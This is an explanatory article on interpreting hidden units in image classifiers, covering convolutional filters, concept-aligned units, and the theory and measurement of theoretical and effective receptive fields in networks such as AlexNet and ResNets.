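# Explaining hidden neurons and layers in vision networks: receptive fields and concept-aligned filters

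## Units, filters and feature maps, and what it takes to explain one

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "bedroom" or "sheepdog". Nearly all classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions whose numerical settings, the weights, are learned from labelled examples. A network computes thousands of intermediate values, its hidden units, between the pixels and the label. One branch of research tries to explain these units one at a time, by finding what makes each unit respond and how its response affects the label.

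The units are arranged in layers. Each layer computes new values from those of the layer before it, and the last layer gives a score for every possible label. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the training loss, a single number that measures how far the network's scores on the training images are from the correct labels. The loss usually depends only on the final scores. No one assigns a function to a unit in the middle layers, so researchers have to work out after training what function, if any, it has.

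### From pixels to feature maps

Most layers in a convolutional neural network (CNN) consist of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides over the layer's input. At each position, the layer multiplies each weight by the value underneath it and adds up the products. These sums, arranged by position, form a new grid called the filter's feature map. The network then usually applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

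Take an image of 5 × 5 pixels in which 1 means bright and 0 means dark, with a bright bar two pixels wide in the upper part, and a 2 × 2 filter that subtracts the left column from the right one:

```
image        filter    convolution     ReLU       pooling
0 0 1 1 0    -1  1     0  2  0 -2      0 2 0 0    2 0
0 0 1 1 0    -1  1     0  2  0 -2      0 2 0 0    1 0
0 0 1 1 0              0  1  0 -1      0 1 0 0
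0 0 0 0 0              0  0  0  0      0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0
```

When the filter covers the second and third columns of the top two rows, the sum is (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) + (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 2. One step to the right, the sum is 0 because both columns are bright and cancel out. At the bar's right-hand edge the sum is −2, which ReLU sets to 0. So in this picture the filter marks only the places where dark changes to bright from left to right. The 1 in the third row comes from the lower corner of the bar, where the filter covers only half an edge.

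The last grid shows max pooling, which shrinks the map from 4 × 4 to 2 × 2 by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. The smaller map still shows that there is an edge in the left half of the image, but not which column it is in. A larger stride also shrinks the map, because the filter moves two or more pixels at a time and so visits fewer positions.

A colour photograph consists of three grids, called channels, for red, green and blue. A filter has a separate slice of weights for each input channel and sums the results across channels. A layer with 96 filters produces 96 feature maps, which become the next layer's input channels. A filter deep in the network may therefore combine hundreds of channels. A reader can see what the edge filter above detects from its four weights, but can learn almost nothing from a deep filter's weights alone.

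In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, an early study of individual units, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) examined a network with five convolutional layers. The first layer produces 96 feature maps of 55 × 55 values. Pooling reduces the grid to 27 × 27 and later to 13 × 13, and a final pooling step after the fifth convolutional layer leaves 256 maps of 6 × 6, together called pool5. Two more layers of 4,096 values each, with no grid, lead to the label scores. Two versions of the network shared this architecture. One was trained on 1.3 million photographs of objects in 1,000 categories from ImageNet, and the other on 2.4 million photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and streets, in 205 categories from Places.

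The meaning of "neuron" varies. In most work on vision networks, a unit is one filter together with its feature map, so pool5 has 256 units. Feucht and Bau (2024) point out in *Neuron Interpretation*, a set of course notes, that some researchers call the whole map a channel and use "neuron" for a single position within it. By that definition pool5 has 256 × 36 = 9,216 neurons, and a claim about what share of neurons detect something is about positions instead of filters.

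### Vision transformers

Many newer networks have no convolutional layers. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, showed that a transformer, an architecture until then used mainly for language processing, classifies images very well if it is first trained on a large amount of data. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. At that size, a 224 × 224 pixel photograph gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens.

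Every layer then uses attention to mix information between tokens. It computes from the tokens how much each one should draw on every other, and adds the resulting weighted mixture to each token. A feed-forward block then works on each token separately. It multiplies the token by a matrix of weights to get a longer list of numbers, applies a function much like ReLU, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the neurons people usually study in a transformer.

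Such a neuron has one value per token. Arranging these values by patch position gives a 14 × 14 grid that looks a lot like a feature map. But attention can carry information from any patch to any other, even in the first layer, so a high value at one spot on the grid is weaker evidence than in a CNN that the cause lies at that spot in the image.

### From the frog's retina to hidden units

The practice of explaining a visual system one unit at a time comes from physiology. In the 1930s H. Keffer Hartline dissected thin bundles of optic nerve fibres from the retinas of frogs and other cold-blooded animals, and split them until only one fibre was active. *The response of single optic nerve fibers* (Hartline, 1938) reported that a fibre responded only when light fell on one restricted region of the retina, and called that region its receptive field. Hartline (1940) mapped these fields with a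 spot of light a twentieth of a millimetre wide. Sensitivity was highest in the centre and faded to almost nothing outside an area about a millimetre across. With a spot a hundred times dimmer, the region that produced any response was much smaller. The measured size of a receptive field therefore depended partly on how strong the stimulus was, a complication that also arises with artificial units.

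Hartline could tell little about a fibre's behaviour from its receptive field. About half the fibres fired briefly when the light came on and again when it went off, some 30 per cent fired only after it went off, and the remaining 20 per cent kept firing as long as it shone. The type of response had no relation to the field's location. In his Nobel lecture, *Visual receptors and retinal interaction*, Hartline (1967) recalled that any small patch of retina lies inside many overlapping fields, belonging to fibres with very different responses.

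Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, took the method from the retina to the brain. They defined a cell's receptive field as the region where light can influence its firing, and found that the shape of the stimulus mattered as much as its position. They classed 233 of their 303 cells as simple. In a simple cell, regions where light excites the cell lie beside regions where light inhibits it, and mapping both with small spots of light was usually enough to predict roughly how the cell would respond to other shapes. Many of these cells responded best to a narrow slit of light at a particular angle, and rotating the slit by more than five or ten degrees usually weakened the response greatly. (The 2 × 2 filter above, with a negative column beside a positive one, is a crude version of the simplest such field.)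 The other 70 cells were complex, and mapping them with spots did not work. One cell did not respond to round spots of any size, and Hubel and Wiesel tried many shapes before they found that a thin horizontal slit would make it fire.

*What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, by Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, describes a procedure for finding the stimulus that most excites a single nerve fibre, then identifying which aspect of it causes the response while everything else may vary. Researchers who study artificial units still broadly follow this procedure. As Feucht and Bau recount, Dumitru Erhan applied the idea to deep networks in 2009 by computing the input that maximises a unit's value. In a network that read handwritten digits, early units responded most strongly to lines and curves in particular positions, and late units to whole digits. Zhou and colleagues instead searched 200,000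 real photographs for the ones that excited each unit most. Unlike the physiologists, anyone with a copy of a network can record every unit on every image, or switch a unit off and run the same image again.

### Three questions about a lamp unit

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) reproduces images for unit 13 of a network trained on Places, captioned "detects table lamps". Zhou and colleagues counted six lamp units in pool5, each tuned to a particular type of lamp. Readers can easily take a claim like "detects table lamps" to mean more than the evidence supports, because there are three separate questions about the unit: where in the image its input comes from, what pattern it responds to, and what the network does with the response.

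The architecture alone determines which pixels can affect a unit. In the network of Zhou and colleagues, a pool5 unit at one grid position can draw only on a square of 195 × 195 pixels, and in practice the pixels that matter fill a smaller area. All 256 units at that position share this square, so we cannot use it to distinguish the fifteen units that respond to buildings from those that respond to lamps. Even a perfect outline of the pixels that excite a lamp unit would not show whether it responds to the shade, to a bright patch on a dark wall, or to a certain curve.

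To find the pattern a unit responds to, Zhou and colleagues showed paid online workers the 60 image regions that excited it most and asked them to name the common theme and mark the regions that did not fit. This gives decent evidence about the unit's strongest responses but much less about the weaker ones, which are far more numerous and also reach the next layer. The method also relies on the unit responding to a single pattern. Zhang and Zhu (2018) say in their survey, *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, that a filter in a high layer usually represents a mixture of patterns, such as both the head and the tail of an animal. These mixed units, usually called polysemantic, are one reason some researchers look for combinations of units instead, and others add a filter loss to training that rewards each filter for responding to a single part.

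Even if the unit fires only at lamps, the next layer may use its value to raise the score for "bedroom" or lower the score for "beach", or may give it so little weight that it hardly matters. Pictures of lamps cannot show which of these happens, so one has to change the unit's value and observe the output. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of explanation. An input-based explanation describes the unit's value, z, as a function of the image. An output-based explanation describes the network's final output as a function of z, with the layer's other units held at the values the image gave them. The paper treats these as different problems that may need different methods, and holds that an ideal explanation would describe both functions, possibly in different words. The second function also depends on the other units, so the same change in z may change the label of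 one photograph and have no effect on another.

A unit's activity can match a concept even when the unit doesn't detect that concept. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a network that generates pictures of kitchens from random numbers. They found that the activity of unit 381 coincides with lampshades in the finished picture, which makes it a lampshade unit by the overlap test they also apply to classifiers. But the unit is active before the picture exists, so it helps draw the lampshade rather than detect it.

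Knowing that a classifier relies on a unit also doesn't establish what the unit responds to. If switching a unit off makes a classifier worse at recognising bedrooms, the classifier was relying on that unit for bedrooms, but the unit could be responding to lamps, pillows or warm light on a wall, all of which appear in bedrooms.

Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) state in the subtitle of *Network model of shape-from-shading* that neural function arises from both receptive and projective fields. A projective field is the set of cells or units that a given one acts on. Recent surveys make similar distinctions, though their terms can obscure them. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, separate methods that measure how well a unit's activity matches a concept from methods that look for a causal relationship. Evidence described as causal can therefore come from experiments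 that change the input and observe the unit, which gives evidence about what the unit responds to, or from experiments that change the unit and observe the output, which gives evidence about what the unit is for.

### How this differs from a heat map

Most explanations of vision networks that a non-specialist will have seen are heat maps, also known as saliency maps. A heat map takes one image and one label and colours each pixel by how much it contributed to the score for that label. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation of a single case local, and gives the example of a doctor who wants to know why one patient's X-ray led to a particular diagnosis. A claim that a unit detects lamps, by contrast, covers every image the network might be given, but only one of the network's many internal variables.

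Neither kind of explanation can replace the other. If a network labels a photograph "bedroom" and a heat map highlights the bedside lamp, the map does not show what about that region mattered, or whether the label depended on one lamp unit, several, or a hundred units that don't respond to lamps in particular. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) makes the same point about heat maps of animals, which hint at where the relevant body parts are without specifying what the model recognised there, such as a beak shape typical of one species. Conversely, a well-tested account of the lamp unit would not explain why this photograph got its label unless someone also showed that the unit was active on it and that this activity changed the score.

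That paper's method combines the two. It traces a label's score backwards through the network, but only through hidden units that the user has picked. This produces a separate heat map of each unit's share in the decision. To read one of these maps as showing where the network used lamps, one still needs independent evidence that the unit responds to lamps.

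## The theory of how much of an image a unit sees

A unit's theoretical receptive field is the square of pixels that can affect it, such as the 195 × 195 pixels behind each pool5 position. Its size follows from the filter sizes and strides. A probability argument from 2016 implies that the influence of the pixels roughly follows a bell curve across the square, and that in a deep network most of them have little effect on the unit. The argument is exact only for very simple networks, so its usefulness depends on how closely real networks resemble them.

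### The theoretical receptive field

Suppose that r neighbouring values in some layer can affect the unit, and that this layer's filter is k values wide and moves with stride s. The first of the r values draws on k values in the layer below, and each further one shifts the filter by s. Together they draw on k + s(r − 1) values. Starting with r = 1 at the unit and repeating this step down to the pixels gives the width of the theoretical receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, solve the recursion to get a single sum:

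```
r = 1 + (k1 − 1) + (k2 − 1)·s1 + (k3 − 1)·s1·s2 + ...
```

Each layer with kernel size k widens the receptive field by k − 1 steps, and the length of a step in pixels is the product of the strides of all earlier layers. Pooling layers follow the same rule. ReLU acts on each value separately, so it does not widen the field.

The network that Zhou and colleagues studied has the layout of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a textbook chapter, gives the filter sizes and strides, and the rest is addition:

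| Layer | Filter width | Stride | Pixels per step | Pixels added | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| pool1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| conv2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 32 | 51 |
| pool2 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 67 |
| conv3 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 99 |
| conv4 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 131 |
| conv5 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 163 |
| pool5 | 3 | 2 | 16 | 32 | 195 |

Zhou and colleagues list the same theoretical sizes for pool1, pool2, conv3, conv4 and pool5. The strides multiply to 32, so the fields of two adjacent pool5 positions are offset by 32 pixels and share 163 of their 195 columns. At the corners of the grid, part of the field falls on padding, the zeros that a network adds around its feature maps so that filters can reach the edge. According to Araujo and colleagues' figures, the field of the top-left position in AlexNet starts 64 pixels outside the picture, which leaves 131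 × 131 real pixels.

When a network has several routes from the image to a unit, the route with the largest field sets the size of the unit's field, provided that the fields of all routes have the same centre. Araujo and colleagues give a field of 212 pixels for VGG-16, a plain stack of small filters, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,507 for ResNet-152. The last two are residual networks, in which shortcuts let data bypass groups of layers. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, give 1,451 for a different implementation of ResNet-152. These networks usually take images 224 pixels wide, so the theoretical field in the two residual networks covers the whole image and doesn't exclude any part of it as an influence on the unit.

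### Counting paths

*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2016) measures how much each pixel matters to a unit by the partial derivative of the unit's value with respect to that pixel, which is the ratio of the change in the unit to a very small change in the pixel. Standard training software can compute these derivatives by setting the gradient to 1 at the unit's position in the output grid and 0 everywhere else, then running the usual backward pass down to the image. The effective receptive field is the region where this influence is not negligible, and the cutoff is a matter of convention.

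The simplest case has one row of pixels, one channel, stride 1, no ReLU, and in every layer a filter of two weights that both equal 1. A pixel affects the unit along paths that pass through one connection per layer. By the chain rule of calculus, each path contributes the product of the weights along it, and the derivative is the sum of these products. Here every product is 1, so the influence of a pixel is simply the number of paths from it to the unit. Counting downwards from the unit through four layers:

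```
unit              1
                1   1
              1   2   1
            1   3   3   1
pixels    1   4   6   4   1
```

Each number is the sum of those directly above it, as in Pascal's triangle. A path through n layers reaches pixel t, counting from 0 at the left, if it turns right in exactly t of them. The number of such paths is the binomial coefficient n!/(t!(n − t)!). With 20 layers, the theoretical field is 21 pixels wide. Only one path leads to each end pixel, while 184,756 lead to the middle one. The middle nine pixels receive 96 per cent of all paths.

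### From paths to a bell curve

For wider filters and unequal weights, Luo and colleagues use the Fourier transform, which turns repeated convolution into repeated multiplication. The result is easier to picture as a random walk, where the filter's weights w(0), w(1), ..., w(k − 1) are nonnegative and scaled to add up to 1. The walk starts at the unit and goes down one layer at a time, moving m places to the right with probability w(m). The probability of ending at a given pixel after n layers equals that pixel's share of the total influence.

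The end point is the sum of n independent random steps, and by the central limit theorem such a sum is approximately Gaussian when n is large. Its variance is n times the variance of one step. If all k weights are equal, the mean step is (k − 1)/2 and the mean squared step is (k − 1)(2k − 1)/6, so

```
variance of one step             = (k − 1)(2k − 1)/6 − (k − 1)²/4 = (k² − 1)/12
standard deviation over n layers = √( n(k² − 1)/12 )
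```

A square filter of equal weights is a horizontal filter multiplied by a vertical one, so in an image the influence forms a round, two-dimensional Gaussian. With 20 layers of 3 × 3 filters, the theoretical field is 1 + 20 × 2 = 41 pixels wide, and the standard deviation is √(20 × 8/12), or about 3.7 pixels. The central 15 × 15 pixels make up 13 per cent of the theoretical field's area but hold about 92 per cent of the influence.

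The formula gives the following for the four depths that Luo and colleagues tested, all with 3 × 3 filters:

| Layers | Theoretical width | Standard deviation | Two standard deviations either side, as a share of the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 1.8 | 66% |
| 10 | 21 | 2.6 | 49% |
| 20 | 41 | 3.7 | 36% |
| 40 | 81 | 5.2 | 26% |

Going from 10 layers to 40 almost quadruples the width of the theoretical field but only doubles the standard deviation of the effective one. The most extreme path, which moves the same way in every layer, determines the theoretical width, so that width grows in proportion to depth. On a typical path, most moves to the left cancel moves to the right, and the remaining distance grows with the square root of the number of layers. The effective field therefore shrinks relative to the theoretical one as 1/√n, where n is the number of layers.

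Unequal weights change the width of the curve but not its shape. Weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ reduce the 20-layer standard deviation to 3.2, while ½, 0 and ½ raise it to 4.5. Luo and colleagues started training with smaller weights in the middle of each filter and larger ones around the edge. In a few runs on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs, this made training 30 per cent faster, but the benefit was not always significant.

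Filter width k has a stronger effect than depth, since the standard deviation grows almost in proportion to k. Fifteen layers of width 3 and one layer of width 31 both have a theoretical field of 31 pixels, but with equal weights their standard deviations are 3.2 and 8.9. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) uses this scaling to argue for a few very large filters over many small ones. *UniConvNet* (2025) combines filters of width 7, 9 and 11, with the aim of widening the effective field while keeping it roughly Gaussian.

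### Random weights and ReLU

The random walk needs non-negative weights because a probability can't be negative, but the weights of an untrained network are random numbers with an average of zero. Luo and colleagues therefore study the variance of the derivative over many random draws of the weights. The derivative averages zero at every pixel. Its variance one layer further down is the sum of the variances at the k × k positions that the filter connects, multiplied by the variance of a weight. Apart from that constant factor, the calculation is the same as for the network of equal weights, so the variance has the same Gaussian profile.

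The result describes an average over many networks. In any one network, the derivative varies irregularly from pixel to pixel. Its typical size is the square root of the variance, and the square root of a Gaussian curve is a Gaussian √2 times as wide, so for 20 layers the relevant standard deviation is about 5.2 pixels rather than 3.7. In the reviews that the conference published alongside the paper (NIPS, 2016), one reviewer asked whether the figures showed variances, and another remarked that single fields came in many shapes even though their average looked Gaussian.

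With independent random weights, the argument also holds for layers with several channels, which a third reviewer had doubted, because summing over channels only multiplies the variance by another constant. The proof assumes the same filter in every layer, but random weights can differ between layers as long as their variances differ only by a constant factor. The central limit theorem describes total influence over a stretch of pixels, so the influence of a single pixel can still lie well above or below the curve.

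ReLU makes the derivative depend on the image. It passes a gradient unchanged where its input is positive and blocks it where the input is negative, so the image determines which paths are open. To simplify the mathematics, Luo and colleagues assume that inputs to ReLU are symmetric around zero and that whether a path is open is independent of the weights and of the gradient arriving from above. Each ReLU is then open half the time and multiplies the variance by a constant. The paper prints this constant as ¼ when it should be ½, but the error doesn't affect the shape. The independence assumption is doubtful even before training, because the weights help determine which inputs are positive. Sigmoid and tanh, older alternatives to ReLU, are nearly linear while the weights are small, so the analysis covers them only at the start of training.

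Luo and colleagues checked the predictions on artificial networks with 3 × 3 filters and random inputs, averaging over 20 runs. Without ReLU, both equal and random weights gave clean Gaussian shapes. With ReLU, the shapes were a bit rougher, partly because the central output is often exactly zero, and then no gradient gets through. Averaging over 100 runs made them smoother.

To measure the effective field's size, they counted the pixels whose value exceeded 4.55 per cent of the centre's and took the square root of the count. They then plotted size against depth on logarithmic axes, where square-root growth is a straight line of slope 0.5. The fitted slope was 0.56, so doubling the depth made the field about 1.47 times as wide, compared with a predicted 1.41. The ratio of effective to theoretical size had a slope of −0.43, against a predicted −0.5. This second result follows from the first,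 because the theoretical width is nearly proportional to depth and the two slopes must differ by about 1. The measurements are good support for square-root growth, at least in networks built to resemble the ones in the proof.

### Strides, dilation and skip connections

A stride makes every later step of the random walk longer, so the variance of each step must be multiplied by the square of its length in pixels. For AlexNet, with equal weights and max pooling treated as averaging, adding these variances gives pool5 a standard deviation of about 30 pixels. Two standard deviations either side of the centre cover 118 of the field's 195 pixels. The last four layers contribute 78 per cent of the variance, so the distribution may not look very Gaussian. Luo and colleagues note more generally that when strides make the field grow exponentially, the bell shape takes many more layers to appear.

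In the extreme case, the stride equals the filter width and neighbouring filter positions do not overlap. Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022), in *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*, show that with equal weights, the effective field is then F^k pixels wide after k layers of filters of width F. Each pixel in the field has exactly one path to the unit above it, so all pixels count equally and their influence does not follow a bell curve.

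Strides can also leave a fine pattern on top of the curve. If a filter three values wide moves two values at a time, neighbouring positions overlap by one value, so every second value feeds two positions and the values in between feed only one. Kim and colleagues attribute a checkerboard pattern in the effective fields of trained ResNets to this uneven overlap.

Dilation spreads a filter's weights apart and skips the values between them. Araujo and colleagues note that a filter of width k dilated by a factor a spans a(k − 1) + 1 values, which replaces k in the recursion. Luo and colleagues replaced three layers of an ordinary 15-layer network with layers dilated by 2, 4 and 8. If all filters are 3 × 3, the theoretical width rises from 31 to 53 pixels and the standard deviation from 3.2 to 8.0. In their experiment, the effective field grew a lot and looked rectangular. This is not surprising,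 since the layer dilated by 8 contributes two thirds of the variance and spreads influence evenly over three widely spaced positions.

Skip connections shrink the effective receptive field. Each block in a residual network adds the output of a few convolutional layers, usually two, to the block's input. A path can go through those layers or bypass them, so D blocks give 2^D combinations. Luo and colleagues treat the effective field as a sum of Gaussians, one for each number of blocks bypassed. The largest group of paths bypasses half the blocks, and its field is 1/√2 times as wide as that of the paths that bypass none. The theoretical field does not shrink, because it depends only on the longest path.

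Long paths also carry less gradient. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) sampled single paths through a trained network of 54 blocks and 110 layers. More than 95 per cent of all possible paths go through 19 to 35 blocks, but the gradient along a path fell roughly exponentially with the number of blocks. Most of the total gradient came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep. Leaving strides aside, 110 layers of 3 × 3 filters would give an effective field with a standard deviation of 8.6 pixels, while 10 to 34 layers give 2.6 to 4.8. Counting layers therefore overstates the effective field of a deep residual network, even when the estimate uses the square root of the count.

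### A derivation from capacity

Donier (2019), in *Capacity allocation through neural network layers*, derives the same Gaussian curve from a model's capacity, which is its number of independent parameters. Capacity allocation divides that number among the inputs according to which dependencies the parameters capture. Donier shows that, under certain conditions, the capacity assigned to one value in a layer passes to the values below it in proportion to the squares of the connecting weights. Squares are never negative, so they can serve as the probabilities of a random walk even when the weights are negative. In a deep network where each layer changes its input only slightly, as in a ResNet, capacity spreads according to a diffusion equation, whose solution is a Gaussian with a width that grows as the square root of the number of layers.

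The conditions are severe. The inputs must be independent of one another, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not. The activation function must be "pseudo-random", meaning that two almost identical inputs can give unrelated outputs. ReLU is about halfway along Donier's scale from linear to fully random. The derivation also assumes that only the last layer is learned. Donier remarks that the assumptions and steps closely resemble those of Luo and colleagues, with capacities in place of gradients. The agreement between the two results therefore adds less support than agreement with an independent method would.

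### Trained weights

Trained filters have negative weights that are neither random nor independent, and Luo and colleagues leave the analysis of negative weights to future work. Two layers are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose one has the weights 1 and 1, which blur, and the other has −1 and 1, a one-dimensional version of the edge filter in the earlier example. The three pixels below the unit then have influences of −1, 0 and 1. The middle pixel has two paths to the unit and the others have one each, but the two paths cancel, so the middle pixel has no influence.

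Some trained filters come closer to the assumptions. Tomasini and colleagues examined VGG11, a plain CNN, before and after training. On ImageNet, the filters in every layer except the first became smoother, with most of their strength in slow variation across the 3 × 3 grid. On CIFAR-10, this happened in layers 2 to 6. In networks trained on a toy task, judging the distance between two bright pixels, the filters became almost uniform. If such filters are also positive, ReLU never blocks anything and the random walk applies directly. But the measurements on photographs use squared values, so they can't distinguish a filter of nine equal negative weights from one of nine equal positive weights. Paths could therefore still cancel each other.

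Training can also change the size of the effective field. Luo and colleagues saw it grow during training in two ResNets. Kim and colleagues found that it stopped growing with depth in the trained ResNets they measured, contrary to the square-root rule. *Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation* (2026) reports that in networks that outline blood vessels, the effective field also largely stopped expanding once larger filters no longer improved the results much, though the theoretical field left room for more. Outside image classification, *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) describes a model whose effective field stays local after training, even though every input can affect every output.

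The size of a trained unit's field thus depends on both the task and the architecture, but the theory takes only the architecture as input. Its curve is therefore the same for every unit in a layer, as is the theoretical field.

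## Measuring receptive fields in trained networks

To find which pixels affect a trained unit, researchers can cover parts of real images and record how the unit's value changes, which gives the unit's empirical receptive field. They can also compute its effective receptive field from gradients. With either method, the measured size depends heavily on the details of the procedure.

### Covering parts of the image

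Zhou and colleagues measured the units of their two networks, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places, as follows:

1. Run 200,000 photographs, about half of objects and half of scenes, through the network, and keep the ones that excite the unit most.
2. Make about 5,000 copies of each of these photographs. Each copy has a randomised patch of 11 × 11 pixels in a different place, and neighbouring places are 3 pixels apart.
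3. Run the copies through the network and record how much the unit's activation differs from its activation on the intact photograph. Arranged by patch position, these differences form a discrepancy map.
4. Shift each map so that the position where the unit fired most strongly is in the centre, then average the maps.

Without the shift, the average for a lamp unit would mostly show where lamps tend to stand in photographs. The table gives the resulting sizes in pixels, treating each field as a square. The last column is for the Places network:

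| Layer | Theoretical width | Measured, Places | Measured, ImageNet | Measured as a share of theoretical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 | 94% |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 | 56% |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 | 53% |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 | 46% |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 | 37% |

A typical pool5 unit in the Places network thus depends mainly on a square covering 14 per cent of the area of its theoretical field. The growth in measured width from layer to layer also fits the random walk with equal weights fairly well. Between pool2 and pool5, the measured width increases 1.9-fold, while the random walk predicts a 2.1-fold increase in the standard deviation. The theoretical width increases 2.9-fold.

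The two networks learned different tasks from different photographs, yet their average receptive field sizes differ by less than two pixels in every layer. This suggests that the architecture largely determines the average size. Individual units within a layer vary much more, although in theory their fields are all the same size. If the ± values are standard deviations across units, which seems likely, roughly a third of the pool5 units in the Places network have fields narrower than 52 pixels or wider than 92. Some of this variation may be measurement noise.

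The patch size limits how finely the method can measure. An 11-pixel patch still overlaps the field when its centre is 5 pixels outside, so the map of a 19-pixel field can be up to 29 pixels wide. The extra 10 pixels matter little at pool5, but at pool1 they are more than half the width of the field.

Zhou and colleagues used the measured fields to cut out the part of each photograph that a unit responded to, and gave these cut-outs to online workers to name. An error in a measured field would therefore have changed what the workers saw.

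### Gradients before and after training

Luo and colleagues measured the effective fields of two residual networks before and after training. One had 17 residual blocks and classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 89 per cent accuracy. It used no pooling or strides, so only its depth and skip connections affected the field. Its theoretical field was 74 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the 32-pixel images. Its effective field grew considerably during training but did not fill the image.

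The other network performed semantic segmentation on street scenes from the CamVid dataset, assigning a label such as "road" or "car" to every pixel. It had 16 residual blocks and halved the resolution four times. Units in its last convolutional layer had a theoretical field of 505 × 505 pixels. Their effective field grew during training from about 100 pixels in diameter to almost 150, or from about 20 to 30 per cent of the theoretical width.

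Luo and colleagues suspect that the usual random starting weights make the field too small, so training has to widen it. Another possible reason is that a network needs some context to tell road from pavement. Two networks are too few to separate these explanations, because in both the field started small and the task may have rewarded context.

### What each method changes

Covering a patch replaces 121 pixels at once with content unrelated to the scene, while a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a single pixel. The two methods can therefore give different results for the same unit on the same photograph.

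Suppose a max pooling step takes the larger of two values, 5.0 from the left half of a lamp and 4.9 from the right half. The gradient passes only through the larger value, so it attributes all the influence to the left half. But covering the left half lowers the unit only to 4.9, and covering the right half changes nothing, so by this measure neither half matters much. Covering both halves, however, might drop the unit to zero.

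ReLU can also make gradients and occlusion disagree. When a unit's output is zero because its input is negative, its gradient is zero for every pixel, but covering something that inhibits the unit could still raise its output above zero. The occluding patch can also affect the unit itself. A patch on a plain wall adds four edges, and a unit that is sensitive to edges may respond to them even though the wall had no effect on it.

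The measured size also depends on which images are used. Zhou and colleagues used only the photographs that excited each unit most, so they measured receptive field sizes for strong responses. Studies based on gradients often average over a whole dataset, where most images may contain little that the unit responds to. One reason for this difference is that occlusion takes about 5,000 runs of the network per photograph, while a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass.

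Both methods usually average results across images, which can hide differences between them. For example, a unit that detects lamps might also use the bedside table, which is to the left of the lamp in some photographs and to the right in others. The average field would extend to both sides, even if the unit never used both sides in the same photograph. Averaging can also make irregular maps look smooth and round, as in Luo and colleagues' random networks.

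### The threshold sets the size

A field that fades gradually has no edge, so its size depends on the cutoff chosen. In a perfectly Gaussian field with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, the central square that contains 20 per cent of the influence is 12 pixels wide. The square for 50 per cent is 21 pixels wide, and the square for 99 per cent is 56. Luo and colleagues' cutoff of 4.55 per cent of the central value gives a size of 44 pixels.

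*Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* reports sizes at several thresholds for trained networks. It compares two ResNets with two versions of RepLKNet, a CNN whose largest filters are 13 or 31 values wide. The measurement used 50 ImageNet photographs resized to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and the centre of each network's last feature map. The table shows how much of the image area is needed to contain a given share of the contributions:

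| Network | 20% of contributions | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.9% | 3.2% | 22.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 1.1% | 3.9% | 34.4% |
| RepLKNet-13 | 11.2% | 30.2% | 96.3% |
| RepLKNet-31 | 16.3% | 43.2% | 98.6% |

The receptive field of ResNet-101 is about 100, 180 or 480 pixels wide, depending on the threshold. RepLKNet-31's field is larger at every threshold, with 18 times the area at the lowest threshold and about 4 times at the highest. The ratio falls partly because RepLKNet-31's field reaches the edges of the image.

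The paper concludes that adding layers to ResNet-101 does little to enlarge its receptive field, but this is true only of the centre of the field, where ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 differ by less than one per cent of the image. At the 99 per cent threshold, the field of ResNet-152 covers about 50 per cent more area than that of ResNet-101, apparently because the extra layers add many weak influences far from the centre.

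Sizes from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Zhou and colleagues do not state a cutoff when describing their procedure, so their 72 pixels and the segmentation network's 150 pixels may be based on different cutoffs. The two measurements also use different methods, occlusion and gradients.

### Large filters, transformers and state-space models

Larger filters widen the receptive field but don't always improve performance. In *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31*, ImageNet accuracy improved as the filters grew from 3 to 13 values wide and then stopped improving. On ADE20K, a segmentation dataset, widening them from 13 to 31 still raised the score by 0.82 points. The width beyond 13 seems to have helped with labelling individual pixels but not whole photographs.

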